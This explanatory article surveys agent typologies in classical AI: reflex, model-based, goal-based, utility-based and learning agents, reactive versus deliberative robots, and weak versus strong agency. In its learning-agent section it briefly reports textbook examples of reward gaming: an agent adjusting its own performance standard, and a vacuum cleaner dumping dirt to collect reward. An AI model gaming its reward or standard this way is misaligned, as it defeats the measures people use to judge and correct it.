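# Graded agent typologies in classical AI and multi-agent systems research

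## What is an agent, and why grade agents at all?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that senses an environment and acts on it. People, robot vacuum cleaners and programs that sort email all fit this definition, and on some readings so does a thermostat. Between the late 1970s and the early 2000s, researchers in AI, robotics and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) built agent typologies, which are schemes that sort such systems by kind or by degree. People who now try to measure how "agentic" an AI system is face many of the same choices.

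### Agents, programs and behaviour

Much of the basic vocabulary comes from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995). They define an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A robot might sense with cameras and act with motors. A program might take in keystrokes, files and network messages, and act by displaying text or writing new files. A percept is what the sensors deliver at one moment, and the percept sequence is everything they have delivered so far.

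A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* has a very small worked example, a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. Its percept has two parts, the square it is on and whether that square is dirty. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. A table of percept sequences and actions describes what it does:

| What it has sensed so far | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| It is on A, which is dirty | Sucks up the dirt |
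| It is on B, which is dirty | Sucks up the dirt |
| It is on A, which is clean | Moves right |
| It is on B, which is clean | Moves left |
| It is on A, which was clean a step ago and is now dirty | Sucks up the dirt |

The table is infinite unless we limit the length of the percept sequences. With four possible percepts at each step, there are 4^10 sequences of length ten, just over a million. The table is a function f: P* → A, where P* is the set of all finite percept sequences and A is the set of actions, and this function is the agent's behaviour. The agent program is the procedure inside the machine that produces this behaviour. Here it needs only one line: if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise move to the other square.

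Quite different programs can produce the same behaviour. Russell and Norvig's example is the square-root key on a calculator. The designer could store a long table of roots, or the program could find the root of x by Newton's method, starting from a guess z = 1 and replacing z with z − (z² − x)/(2z) until z² is close enough to x. The user would see the same digits either way. (For chess, a table is infeasible because it would need about 35^100 entries.) A typology would put the two calculators in the same class if it sorted by behaviour, but not if it sorted by program, so it helps to check which of these each scheme is meant to sort by.

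Russell and Norvig also write that an agent is an architecture plus a program. The architecture is the device that passes percepts to the program and carries out the actions the program selects. Agent builders still use a similar division. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent as a model plus a "harness", the code that assembles the model's input, calls tools and runs the loop. Elsewhere in the agent literature, "architecture" usually means the way a designer divides up the agent program itself.

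### A thermostat and a payroll program

If input counts as sensing and output as acting, then a thermostat that reads the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off is an agent. So is every program, including a payroll program that reads hours and wage rates once a month and prints the cheques. Russell and Norvig accept this because they regard the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems". One can view a pocket calculator as an agent that displays 4 after sensing "2 + 2 =", but they add in the later edition that this hardly helps anyone understand the calculator.

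Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, wanted a sharper distinction between agents and other programs, so they require an agent to act over time, on its own agenda, and in a way that affects what it senses later. The thermostat qualifies because the heating changes the next temperature it reads. The payroll program does not, because its cheques do not normally alter its next input and it stops after each run. Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998), in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, exclude the thermostat. They grant that it works in an environment without anyone's intervention, but they reserve "agent" for systems that also act flexibly, by responding to events, taking the initiative and dealing with others.

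The two groups agree on how a thermostat works but disagree about how much a system needs before it is worth calling an agent. Wooldridge and Jennings, in *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, observe that even a transistor qualifies if agency is defined as autonomous rational action. They then consider a stricter condition from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, that agents are "high-level" systems which use symbols and perhaps reason explicitly. This condition excludes transistors and thermostats, but also some of the most impressive robots of the time, which Rodney Brooks of MIT had deliberately built without explicit reasoning. Adopting such a yes-or-no test therefore means taking a side in a debate about how intelligence works that was very active in the 1980s.

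### Planners and reactive robots

Until about 1985, most researchers built mobile robot controllers on a pattern called sense-plan-act (Gat, 1998, *On Three-Layer Architectures*). One component turns sonar or camera data into a model of the world. A second, the planner, uses the model to work out a series of actions that would achieve a goal. A third carries out the actions. The best-known planner, STRIPS, dates from 1971 and stores its model as logical statements. Each action has a list of statements that must already be true, a list that the action makes false and a list that it makes true. For example, going through a door requires "the door is open", deletes "the robot is in room 1" and adds "the robot is in room 2". STRIPS searches for a series of actions that makes the goal true.

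In their survey *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) call a system deliberative if it contains an explicit symbolic model of the world and makes decisions by logical, or nearly logical, reasoning over that model.

Deliberative systems could take too long to plan. If ten actions are possible at each step, there are 10^12 possible twelve-step plans, and each further step multiplies that number by ten. Jennings and colleagues call the result "calculative rationality": the planner's answer would have been the best one when it started computing, but it may arrive too late to be useful. David Chapman proved that planning from scratch is, in many circumstances, undecidable, which means that no procedure can settle every case. Gat mentions "running researcher syndrome", in which a real robot follows an outdated plan while its builder chases it to press the emergency stop.

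Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided the work differently. Where others split a controller into sensing, modelling, planning and acting, Brooks split it into whole behaviours and ordered them as levels of competence:

- 0: avoid contact with objects
- 1: wander without hitting things
- 2: head for distant places that look reachable
- 3: build a map and plan routes
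- 4: notice changes in the surroundings
- 5: reason about identifiable objects
- 6: make and carry out plans that change the world
- 7: reason about how objects behave, and adjust the plans

The builder completes and debugs level 0, then never changes it. Level 1 is a new layer on top that can read level 0's internal signals and replace some of them with its own. Each layer is a network of small finite-state machines, devices that switch between a fixed set of states as messages arrive. The layers run in parallel, so if an upper one is too slow, the lower ones still protect the robot. Brooks named this design the subsumption architecture.

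It became the standard example of a reactive architecture, which Wooldridge and Jennings define as one with no central symbolic world model and no complex symbolic reasoning. The term is easy to confuse with reactivity, a property of behaviour that means responding to changes in good time. A fast enough planner would show reactivity without having a reactive architecture.

The two camps were closer at the start than the later polemics suggest. Levels 3, 6 and 7 all involve planning or reasoning, and Gat points out that the 1986 paper presents layering as compatible with the traditional method. Brooks later argued that intelligent behaviour needs neither explicit representations nor abstract reasoning of the kind symbolic AI proposed. However, a historical review with the same title as one of his papers, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes Brooks as rejecting explicit goals and traditional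 representation schemes while allowing "partial models of the world".

Robots provided evidence for both sides. Subsumption robots moved quickly around laboratories while the planning robots were still computing. Their high point was Herbert, which looked for soda cans in offices and retrieved them, but Gat found no record of Herbert completing the whole task without a fault. A smaller robot called Tooth, with two 8-bit processors and about 2,000 bytes of memory for each, collected styrofoam cups through dozens of trials without failing. Tooth also had layers, but the upper ones gave advice to the lower ones instead of overriding them. Gat had designed a competing architecture and was hardly a neutral judge, but concedes that Herbert's task was much harder. Jennings and colleagues list more general weaknesses. A purely reactive system can use only current sensor data, it is hard to see how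 it could learn, and beyond about ten layers the interactions become too complex to understand.

By the early 1990s most researchers had concluded that most problems needed both reaction and deliberation. Several groups independently arrived at three-layer hybrids, and Gat explains the number of layers by the kind of information each one uses. The bottom layer stores almost nothing and reacts to its sensors, the middle layer keeps a record of the past, and the top layer makes predictions about the future. It made little sense to ask whether a robot with all three layers was reactive or deliberative, but one could still ask how much of each it had, and later typologies did so in various ways. Nwana (1996), in *Software agents*, made deliberative versus reactive one axis of a typology. Wooldridge and Jennings require every agent to have both reactivity and proactiveness (taking the initiative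 in pursuit of goals), which looks like a settlement of the same dispute.

### The spread of the word

Meanwhile, the term "agent" was starting to be applied to software as well as robots. Oren Etzioni's reply to Brooks, *Intelligence without Robots*, argues that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and that experiments in them require less money, effort and expertise than experiments with robots. Companies readily adopted the term. In *What's An Agent, Anyway?*, Foner (1993) writes of "buzzword frenzy" and gives examples of products. Magnet, which its maker advertised as "the first intelligent agent for the Macintosh", was essentially a file-finder. At Your Service, sold as a personal assistant called Phil, spoke a greeting when the computer started, announced new email and reminded people to rest their hands.

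In *Software Agents*, Jennings and Wooldridge (1996) wrote that agents were probably the fastest-growing area of information technology, but that nobody agreed on what an agent was. Market forecasts also varied. Wooldridge and Jennings cite a prediction by the consultancy Ovum that the agent industry would be worth US$3.5 billion worldwide by 2000. Nwana, using other Ovum figures, arrived at $3.9 billion or more for the United States and Europe alone. The second figure is larger even though it covers fewer countries, so Ovum had either raised its forecast or changed what it counted.

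Wooldridge and Jennings worried that "agent" might become a "noise" term, used by everyone without conveying anything. They did not consider the lack of a definition a disaster in itself, since people could build useful systems without one. Jennings and colleagues reported a further fear that overselling agents would provoke the kind of backlash AI had suffered in the 1980s. Grading was a natural response to these worries. Nwana preferred to treat "agent" as an umbrella term and define the types beneath it, because a single loose definition would let people relabel almost any old software as an agent. Franklin and Graesser hoped for a set of names that researchers could use without misunderstanding one another.

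Engineers of remotely operated machines had started grading earlier and for a more practical reason. They had to choose which decisions to leave to the operator and which to give to the computer.

### Ladders, property lists and profiles

The resulting typologies take three forms.

- A ladder, such as Brooks's levels, ranks every system on one scale, but it has no rung for a system with a higher ability and without a lower one.
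- A property list, such as the one Franklin and Graesser drew up, can record any combination of abilities, but only as present or absent.
- A profile records how much of each ability a system has, but it yields no overall ranking until someone decides how to weigh one ability against another.

Ladders, property lists and profiles differ in how many kinds of agent they can distinguish. Franklin and Graesser list nine properties. Every agent has four of them by definition, and the other five can vary: communicating, learning, moving between machines, acting without a script, and having a personality. A ladder that added these five one at a time would have six classes, counting the bottom rung. A list that records whether each property is present allows 2^5 = 32 combinations, and a profile that gives each property one of four degrees allows 4^5 = 1,024. Many pairs of profiles have no natural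 order. For example, a system that scores 3 for learning and 1 for communicating is neither more nor less of an agent than one with the scores reversed.

Describing the thermostat with a profile of scores settles most of the disagreement over it. It would score high on working without intervention and on responding in time, and close to zero on initiative and on dealing with others. Franklin and Graesser could agree with Jennings and colleagues on all four scores and still disagree about whether to call it an agent.

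### A short chronology

- 1978: Sheridan and Verplank's levels of automation
- 1986: Brooks's levels of competence
- 1995: Russell and Norvig's ladder of agent programs; Wooldridge and Jennings's weak and strong agency
- 1996: Franklin and Graesser's taxonomy; Nwana's typology of software agents
- 1998: Castelfranchi and Falcone's levels of delegation and help
- 2000: Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's types and levels of automation
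- 2000s: the Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems framework
- 2012: the US Defense Science Board's report on autonomy
- 2023 to 2026: profiles of AI agents, among them those of Chan and colleagues, Shavit and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel

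## What does each step from reflex agent to learning agent add?

Russell and Norvig sort agent programs by the information they use to choose an action. The simplest programs use only the current percept, while the most elaborate predict the results of each action and compare them. Another textbook, published eight years earlier, sorted agents similarly.

### Tropistic, hysteretic and knowledge-level agents

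The last chapter of *Logical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (1987), by Michael Genesereth and Nils Nilsson, starts with tropistic agents and continues with hysteretic and knowledge-level agents. A tropism is an automatic turn towards or away from a stimulus, as when a plant grows towards the light. Hysteresis, a term from physics, means that a system's response depends on its history.

Let S be the set of states the environment can be in, P the set of percepts and A the set of actions. A tropistic agent needs two functions:

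- see: S → P, which gives the percept that each state produces
- action: P → A, which gives the action for each percept

A hysteretic agent also has a set I of internal states. It keeps the function see, and its other two functions are:

- next: I × P → I, which updates the internal state after each percept
- action: I × P → A, which makes the action depend on the internal state as well as the percept

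In *Designing and Modelling Situated Agents Systematically*, Prokopenko, Kowalczyk and colleagues use variants of both classes to program a team of simulated footballers. A tropistic player can follow the rule "if the ball is near, kick it". A hysteretic player can remember where the opponents' goal is and kick the ball that way. Prokopenko mentions in *On Situated Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems* that the team came third in a regional tournament in 1998.

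A knowledge-level agent is a hysteretic agent whose internal state is a database of logical sentences. If D is the set of possible databases, the update function becomes next: D × P → D. Wooldridge (1999), in a textbook chapter also called *Intelligent Agents*, gives the example of a plant controller whose database might contain Open(valve221) and Temperature(reactor4726, 321). Wooldridge describes a "deliberate" agent, which chooses its actions by proof. The program takes each possible action a in turn, tries to prove Do(a) from the database, and performs a if it succeeds. If it fails for every action, it looks for one that the database does not forbid, meaning one for which it cannot prove ¬Do(a). If there is none, it does nothing.

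A tropistic agent has to respond to the same percept in the same way every time. Adding memory makes it a hysteretic agent, which can respond differently depending on its internal state. A knowledge-level agent stores that state as a database of sentences. This makes no new behaviour possible, because a database is just one way to store an internal state, so for every knowledge-level agent there is some hysteretic agent that behaves identically. But it lets the designer describe the agent by what it believes and ignore how the machine stores those beliefs.

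### Simple reflex agents

Russell and Norvig develop four agent designs from one example, an automated taxi. The taxi senses with cameras, a speedometer, satellite positioning, sonar and a microphone. It can steer, accelerate, brake and talk to the passenger, and it should make the trip safe, fast, legal, comfortable and profitable.

The designer cannot write a table with an action for every percept sequence. A single camera delivers 50 megabytes a second, or 1.44 × 10^12 bits an hour, so a table for one hour of driving would need 2^(1.44 × 10^12) entries. (The textbook gives a smaller exponent, apparently because it counts bytes as bits.) Most of those entries would follow a few patterns. For example, whenever the car in front brakes, the taxi should brake too, whatever the rest of the image contains.

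A simple reflex agent stores such regularities as condition–action rules. In outline, its program is:

```
description ← interpret(percept)
rule ← first rule whose condition fits the description
return the rule's action
```

Interpreting the percept takes a lot of work, since the taxi's program has to get from a million pixels to "the car in front is braking". After that it only has to match a rule. This makes reflex agents fast, but they fail whenever the current percept does not contain enough information to choose the right action. If the car in front has a central brake light, one image is enough to tell that it is braking. Older cars had various arrangements of tail lights, brake lights and turn signals, and a single image of two red lights might show any of them. The taxi would have to compare the image with the previous one to detect the lights coming on.

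The two-square vacuum cleaner has a simpler form of the same problem. With sensors for both dirt and location, its one-line reflex program works perfectly. Without the location sensor, its only percepts are "dirty" and "clean". The rule for "dirty" is still to suck, but the rule for "clean" has to be a single fixed action, and none works. If the rule is to move left, a machine that starts on the left-hand square keeps pushing against the wall and never reaches the other square, and moving right fails in the same way for a machine that starts on the right.

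The machine can escape the loop by tossing a coin whenever its square is clean. Each toss gives it a one-half chance of crossing, so it takes an average of 2 moves to reach the other square (1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + … = 2). But there is no upper limit, and in one case out of 1,024 it will still be on its first square after ten tosses. A single bit of memory works better because the machine can remember which way it last tried to go and then try the other way, reaching both squares within two moves.

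Random choices cannot replace memory in every task. In one of Russell and Norvig's exercises, a vacuum cleaner has to clean a room, return to its home square and switch itself off. It gains 100 points for each piece of dirt, and loses 1 point for each action and 1,000 for switching off anywhere but home. Students must explain why no pure reflex agent can return home and shut itself off. A clean home square gives the same dirt and home readings before the job as after it. If those readings triggered a rule to switch off, the machine would stop before cleaning the room, but without such a rule it would keep running after the room was clean.

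### Reflex agents with internal state

The next design keeps a running description of the world and updates it with every percept:

```
state ← update(state, last action, percept)
rule ← first rule whose condition fits the state
return the rule's action
```

In later editions, Russell and Norvig call this a model-based reflex agent. The update requires knowing how the world changes by itself, such as that an overtaking car will usually be closer than it was a moment ago. It also requires knowing what the agent's own actions do, such as that changing lanes leaves a gap in the old lane, or that driving north on a freeway for five minutes puts the taxi about five miles further north.

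With this knowledge the taxi can keep track of things it does not currently sense. When it is not checking the rear-view mirror, its percept is the same whether or not there is a car in the next lane, but whether it can safely change lanes depends on that car. Russell and Norvig call two states of the world "significantly different" if they require different actions, and memory is useful when such states produce the same percept. An agent does not need to distinguish every pair of states. Wooldridge gives the example of a thermostat in a world described by two facts, whether the room is warm enough and whether John Major is Prime Minister. The thermostat distinguishes states only by temperature, which is enough because who is Prime Minister does not affect whether the heating should be on.

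A model-based reflex agent uses its model only to work out what the world is like now. It still chooses actions by matching rules. At a road junction, the taxi can turn left, turn right or go straight on, and the best choice depends on where the passenger wants to go, which even a perfect description of the junction does not include. A designer could write turning rules for one destination, but would have to replace them all for another.

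### Goal-based agents

A goal-based agent has an explicit description of the situations it should bring about, such as being at the passenger's destination. Russell and Norvig leave the detailed programs to their chapters on search and planning, but the core of one would be:

```
state ← update(state, last action, percept)
for each sequence of actions, predict the state it would lead to
return the first action of a sequence that ends in a goal state
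```

The model-based reflex agent already has information about what actions do, and uses it to keep its description of the world up to date. The goal-based agent uses the same kind of information to predict the results of actions it might take.

The reflex taxi brakes because it follows a rule. A goal-based taxi could in principle work out that a car with its brake lights on will slow down, and that only braking will avoid hitting it. This takes longer and produces the same result in this case, but the goal-based taxi is easier to adapt when conditions change. If it starts to rain, the taxi can update its knowledge of how well its brakes work, and everything that depends on braking will change accordingly. A designer of the reflex taxi would have to rewrite many rules. Similarly, giving the goal-based taxi a new destination requires changing only its goal.

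A goal divides outcomes into those that satisfy it and those that do not. Many routes take the taxi to its destination, and some are quicker, safer or cheaper than others, but all satisfy the goal.

### Utility-based agents

A utility function assigns a number to each state, or to each sequence of states, with higher numbers for the preferred ones. A utility-based agent has such a function in its program and uses it in place of the test for a goal:

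```
state ← update(state, last action, percept)
for each sequence of actions, compute the expected utility:
    the sum over outcomes of probability × utility
return the first action of the sequence with the highest expected utility
```

In an invented example, a taxi can take a passenger to the airport by the motorway or the back roads. The motorway takes 20 minutes, or 60 if there is a jam, which has probability 0.1. The back roads always take 27 minutes. If the goal is just "be at the airport", both routes are certain to achieve it, so a goal-based agent has no reason to prefer either and will take whichever its search finds first.

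If the utility function subtracts one point per minute, the expected utility of the motorway is −(0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60) = −24 and that of the back roads is −27, so the taxi takes the motorway. If the passenger also has a flight, check-in closes in 45 minutes and missing it subtracts another 100 points, the motorway's expected utility falls to −24 − 0.1 × 100 = −34. The back roads stay at −27, so the taxi should take them instead. The two routes are equally good when missing the flight subtracts 30 points.

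With a better goal, such as "be at the airport within 45 minutes", a goal-based planner looking for guaranteed success would also have picked the back roads. Russell and Norvig note that one can sometimes translate a utility function into a set of goals that leads to identical decisions. But if the back roads also had a 2% chance of a closed bridge, neither route would guarantee success, and the planner would need some way to compare a 2% risk with a 10% risk. Utility also helps when goals conflict, because the function specifies how much speed to give up for how much safety.

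A utility-based agent needs more computation than a goal-based agent because it may have to compare many alternatives before it acts, whereas a goal-based agent can stop as soon as it finds an action that satisfies the goal.

### Learning can be added to any of them

Many recent accounts put a fifth class, the learning agent, above the utility-based agent. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) credits Russell and Norvig with five architectures. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) sorts agents into five categories by "level of intelligence", puts learning agents last, and says they can handle complexities that goal-based and utility-based agents cannot. In *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (2026), learning agents come last on a "spectrum of sophistication", and language-model agents that do not learn often fall in the goal-based class.

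In Russell and Norvig's own scheme, learning is an addition to four basic agent designs rather than a fifth design. In 1995, their chapter on agents covered only these four designs and left the general model of a learning agent for a much later chapter on machine learning. In the second edition (2003), they moved that model into the chapter on agents as a way of extending the existing designs. The slides for a later edition list "four basic types in order of increasing generality", with a note that designers can turn all of them into learning agents. The fourth edition (2020) still has four basic kinds of agent program, followed by an explanation of how to make any of them learn.

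A learning agent has four parts:

- The performance element takes in percepts and selects actions. It is the whole of what was previously the agent, and can be any of the four designs.
- The critic compares the results with a fixed performance standard and reports how well the agent is doing.
- The learning element uses this feedback to change the performance element.
- The problem generator suggests actions that may be worse in the short run but will provide useful experience.

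Suppose the taxi needs more distance to stop on a wet road than it predicted and ends up too close to the car in front. The critic rates this as a poor result, and the learning element lengthens the predicted braking distance for wet roads. The problem generator might then propose a few test stops on an empty wet street, which the performance element would never choose because they only delay the trip.

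The critic needs a standard from outside the agent because percepts alone do not show whether a result is good. An agent free to adjust its own standard could also improve its score that way, much as people who fail tend to tell themselves they never wanted the thing anyway, which Russell and Norvig call "sour grapes". The external standard must also be well chosen. Russell and Norvig warn that if a vacuum cleaner is rewarded for the amount of dirt it picks up, a clever agent could bring in a load of dirt every morning and quickly clean it up again.

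What the learning element can change depends on the design it is attached to:

| Performance element | Example of what the taxi could learn |
| --- | --- |
| Simple reflex | How hard to brake when the lights in front come on |
| Reflex with internal state | How fast overtaking cars tend to approach |
| Goal-based | Which roads lead to which destinations |
| Utility-based | How much passengers dislike sharp turns compared with delay |

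This is why learning does not belong at the top of the ladder. A thermostat might learn from complaints when to switch on the heating, while a chess program that does not learn might search many moves ahead and compare the resulting positions by a fixed formula. A ladder with learning agents as its fifth rung would rank the thermostat above the chess program, although the thermostat only matches the current temperature to a rule. It is more accurate to record separately which of the four designs a system has and whether it learns.

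Learning nevertheless lets an agent operate in unknown environments and acquire abilities beyond its initial knowledge (*From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator*, 2025), which none of the four designs allows by itself. Russell and Norvig connect learning with autonomy, which they define as the extent to which an agent relies on its experience rather than on what its designer built in.

### Why the rung is hard to judge from outside

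The ladder ranks programs, so two systems that behave identically, like the two square-root calculators, can belong on different rungs. The extreme case is the table-driven agent, which stores every percept so far and looks up the action for the whole sequence. Russell and Norvig give four reasons why nobody should build one:

- The table would be too large. The 35^100 entries for chess come to roughly 10^154.
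- The designer would need far too long to fill it in.
- Every choice is built in, so the agent would be lost if the environment changed unexpectedly.
- Even with a learning mechanism, the agent would take forever to learn the right entries.

The size of the table depends heavily on the sensors. In another exercise, a vacuum cleaner works in a room of four squares and can always finish in nine actions. With three on–off sensors, there are eight possible percepts at each step, and the table needs 8 + 8² + … + 8⁹ = 153,391,688 entries. Two of the sensors are unnecessary for this room. Without them, there are only two possible percepts at each step, and the table needs only 1,022 entries.

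If someone could fill in the table correctly, the table-driven agent would play the same chess as a program that searches ahead, so none of the four objections is that it would do the wrong thing. An observer who could see only the moves could not tell that the agent's program contains no goals or utilities.

If a system that does not randomise responds to the same final percept in different ways after different histories, it cannot be a simple reflex agent. But even a record of its responses to every percept sequence up to some length could not show whether it is a reflex agent with internal state, a goal-based agent or a utility-based agent. This is because a reflex agent with internal state can implement any function from percept sequences to actions, by storing the whole sequence so far as its state and having one rule for each sequence. Wooldridge shows the converse, that every agent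 with internal state has a behaviourally equivalent one defined directly on histories. Adding internal state to a simple reflex agent therefore expands the range of possible behaviour, as it did for Genesereth and Nilsson, but adding goals or utilities does not expand it further.

Because real systems have limited memory, an observer can infer somewhat more from their behavior about how they work. A taxi that drove sensibly to thousands of addresses its designer had never heard of could hardly be using a separate list of turns for each one. If it also adjusted its braking, route and speed the first time it drove in snow, the best explanation would be that it predicts the effects of its actions. This would be good evidence that its program contains goals or utilities, but not proof, since the designer might have written rules for snow in advance.

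A designer may also have done the reasoning before the agent existed. Russell and Norvig ask students whether a driver should always signal before turning, never signal, or check the mirrors and signal only if another driver could see it. They then ask separately what kind of reasoning leads to the answer and what kind of agent could carry it out. A designer might arrive at "always signal" by reasoning about utility, weighing the tiny effort of signalling against the small chance of missing a car in the mirror. A taxi needs only one reflex rule to follow that policy.

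A utility-based agent has to contain an explicit utility function that its program uses to choose actions. Being describable by a utility function is not enough. In the same chapter, Russell and Norvig write that one can describe any rational agent as possessing a utility function, and if utilities may apply to whole histories of percepts and actions, it is easy to find one even for an agent that is not sensible at all. For example, the function could assign 1 to every history in which the system does exactly what it in fact does, and 0 to every other history. A thermostat stuck in the "off" position then maximises its utility perfectly. This description is true, but it adds nothing to what we already knew about the thermostat and does not make it a utility-based agent.

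Russell and Norvig describe every agent, even the simplest, by its percepts, actions, goals and environment, but explain in a footnote that the agent need not represent these goals internally. A part-sorting robot has the "goal" of putting parts in the right bins in the sense that its owner will judge it by whether it does so. It is a goal-based agent only if its program contains a description of parts in the right bins and uses that description to choose movements. Placing a system in the typology therefore generally requires examining its design as well as its behaviour.

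Their view that "agent" is a tool for analysis fits with this. They illustrate it with a clock, which one can regard as an inanimate object or as a degenerate agent whose percept sequence is always empty. If its owner flies from California to Australia, the clock will show the wrong time, but they still count it as acting rationally because it cannot sense the move. Although a separate rung for clocks would be pointless for most purposes, Prokopenko and colleagues include a "Clockwork agent" in their hierarchy of footballers. It has a timer as its only sensor and carries out fixed commands at fixed times, and they extend it to build the tropistic player.

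### Which environments need which design

In 1995 Russell and Norvig concluded that the right design depends on the agent's percepts, actions, goals and environment, and that the designs differ in efficiency, compactness and flexibility. They did not recommend the top rung for every job. To help with the choice, they classify environments by five properties:

- Accessible: the sensors give the complete state of the environment, or at least everything relevant to the choice of action.
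- Deterministic: the current state and the chosen actions completely determine the next state.
- Episodic: experience divides into separate episodes, and what the agent does in one has no effect on later ones.
- Static: the environment does not change while the agent is deliberating.
- Discrete: there is a limited number of distinct percepts and actions.

Later editions use "fully observable" for accessible and "stochastic" and "sequential" for the opposites of deterministic and episodic. They also add a sixth property, whether there are other agents to deal with. The 1995 classification includes these examples:

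| Environment | Accessible | Deterministic | Episodic | Static | Discrete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image analysis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Semi | No |
| Part-picking robot | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Chess without a clock | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Backgammon | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poker | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Taxi driving | No | No | No | No | No |

("Semi" means that the environment stays the same while the agent deliberates but its score does not, as in chess with a clock.)

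A program that labels satellite images can, in principle, be a simple reflex agent, because the right label depends only on the current image. Poker requires memory, because the other players' cards are hidden and their earlier bets provide clues. An inaccessible environment does not always require memory, however. The part-picking robot's camera misses some things, but each part on the conveyor belt is a separate episode, so remembering the previous part would not help the robot sort the current one.

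Chess is accessible, so a player can nearly ignore how the position arose, although castling and draws by repetition depend on earlier moves. But chess is not episodic, and the effect of a move may appear only many moves later, so a player needs to look ahead. A pure goal-based program would search for a line of play that ends in checkmate, but checkmate is usually too far away to find. Russell and Norvig therefore treat game-playing programs as utility-based agents, which score the positions they can reach and compare them. Backgammon adds another reason to use numbers, because the dice make every plan uncertain and the program has to weigh good outcomes against bad ones by their probability.

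These properties depend on both the agent and its environment. The two-square room was accessible only to the vacuum cleaner with a location sensor, and a cheap sensor did the same job as a more complicated program. Likewise, a law requiring central brake lights let a simpler taxi program recognise a braking car. An agent's builder can therefore choose to improve its program, improve its sensors or simplify its surroundings.

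A dynamic environment makes the choice harder because a slow program may act too late. Taxi driving has none of the five convenient properties, so a taxi seems to need memory, foresight and a way to weigh risks. But if a child runs into the road, the taxi has to brake before it could finish comparing the expected utilities of several manoeuvres. A sensible designer would combine designs, as the builders of three-layer robots did. The taxi would use a utility-based program, from the highest rung, to choose routes and a reflex rule, from the lowest, for emergency braking.

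## What separates weak agency from strong agency?

Russell and Norvig rank agents by how their programs choose actions. In their 1995 survey, Wooldridge and Jennings identified two main ways researchers used the word "agent", one weak and fairly uncontroversial, the other stronger and more open to dispute. The weak definition is called weak because it demands less of a system, so more systems satisfy it.

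### Four properties

A computer system has weak agency if it has all of these:

- Autonomy: it operates without direct intervention from people or other systems, and has some control over its own actions and internal state.
- Social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of agent-communication language.
- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there.
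- Proactiveness: besides responding to events, it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals.

The environment can be physical, a user at a screen, a group of other agents or the Internet. One of the survey's examples is the "softbot", or software robot, whose environment is an operating system such as Unix. It acts through commands like mv, which moves a file, and senses through commands like ls, which lists the files in a directory.

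Wooldridge and Jennings, citing the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, use autonomy to mean freedom from intervention. Wooldridge later explained an agent's control over its state and actions by comparing agents with objects in object-oriented programming. An object can keep its data private, so it controls its own state. But once a programmer makes one of its methods public, any other object can run that method at any time. Unlike an agent, the object can't refuse, so it doesn't control its own actions.

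Wooldridge also set a stricter standard for social ability than the one in the 1995 wording. Exchanging data, as millions of computers do every day, is not enough to meet it. Other agents have their own goals, so an agent may have to negotiate for their help or do something it would not otherwise do, such as pay them.

All four properties come in degrees, and the definition does not specify how much of each is enough. People who used the weak notion applied it loosely. The survey quotes two of them, Michael Genesereth and Steven Ketchpel, as saying that an agent can be as simple as a subroutine, although it is typically larger. A subroutine that runs only when another program calls it shows little initiative. But a strict reading excludes a robot that collects soda cans very well and never communicates with anyone.

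### What the strong notion adds

A strong agent has the four properties of a weak agent, and its designers also think of it or build it using concepts normally applied to people, usually mental ones such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Some researchers went further and worked on emotional agents, and Wooldridge and Jennings also mention giving an agent a cartoon face.

Every strong agent is also a weak one, so the two notions form a two-level hierarchy. Strong agents are not necessarily more capable, and a weak agent might do its job much better than a strong one programmed with many "beliefs" and "intentions". A program that contains explicit beliefs and intentions but never interacts with other agents fits neither level, because it lacks one of the four properties that both require.

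The survey lists four further attributes that people sometimes discussed in connection with agency:

- Mobility: the agent can move around an electronic network.
- Veracity: it will not knowingly communicate false information.
- Benevolence: agents have no conflicting goals, so each always tries to do what others ask of it.
- Rationality: it acts to achieve its goals and not to prevent their achievement, as far as its beliefs permit.

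Of mobility, veracity, benevolence and rationality, only mobility is an ability in the ordinary sense. Wooldridge and Jennings describe the other three as assumptions, which a theorist makes about agents before working out how they will behave together. Benevolence is a particularly strong assumption because it removes the need for negotiation, which Wooldridge later treated as central to social ability.

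*Agent-oriented programming* (Shoham, 1993) describes a car factory in which benevolence fails. A welding robot called Calvin has promised to weld ten car bodies for Alfred, who handles the regular orders. Brenda, who handles special orders, asks Calvin to commit to four more that day. Calvin declines because this would conflict with its promise to Alfred, who refuses to release it. The program that coordinates the plant then orders Calvin to weld two of Brenda's cars first, followed by as many of Alfred's as time allows. Shoham offered this as an example of a future application. It shows why a designer might want to use words like "promise". The conflict is easy to follow in those terms and would be tedious to describe as changes to variables.

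### Beliefs as a way of predicting behaviour

In an earlier version of their survey, Wooldridge and Jennings took the view that an agent is something that appears to have beliefs and desires. They had rejected the seemingly simpler definition of an agent as something that acts, partly because actions are hard to identify. For example, in 1914 Gavrilo Princip pulled a trigger, fired a gun, killed Archduke Ferdinand and perhaps started the First World War, and these all describe the same event.

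The philosopher Daniel Dennett had worked out what "appears to" could mean. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considers someone who is playing chess against a computer and wants to predict its next move. There are three ways to do it:

- From the physical stance, one applies the laws of nature to the machine's physical state. This would work in principle, but it would take absurdly long. It is more useful for predicting breakdowns, such as that nothing will happen because the machine is not plugged in.
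- From the design stance, one follows the steps of the program and assumes that the machine works as designed.
- From the intentional stance, one assumes that the machine has certain information and certain goals, such as winning pieces and giving checkmate, and works out the most rational move.

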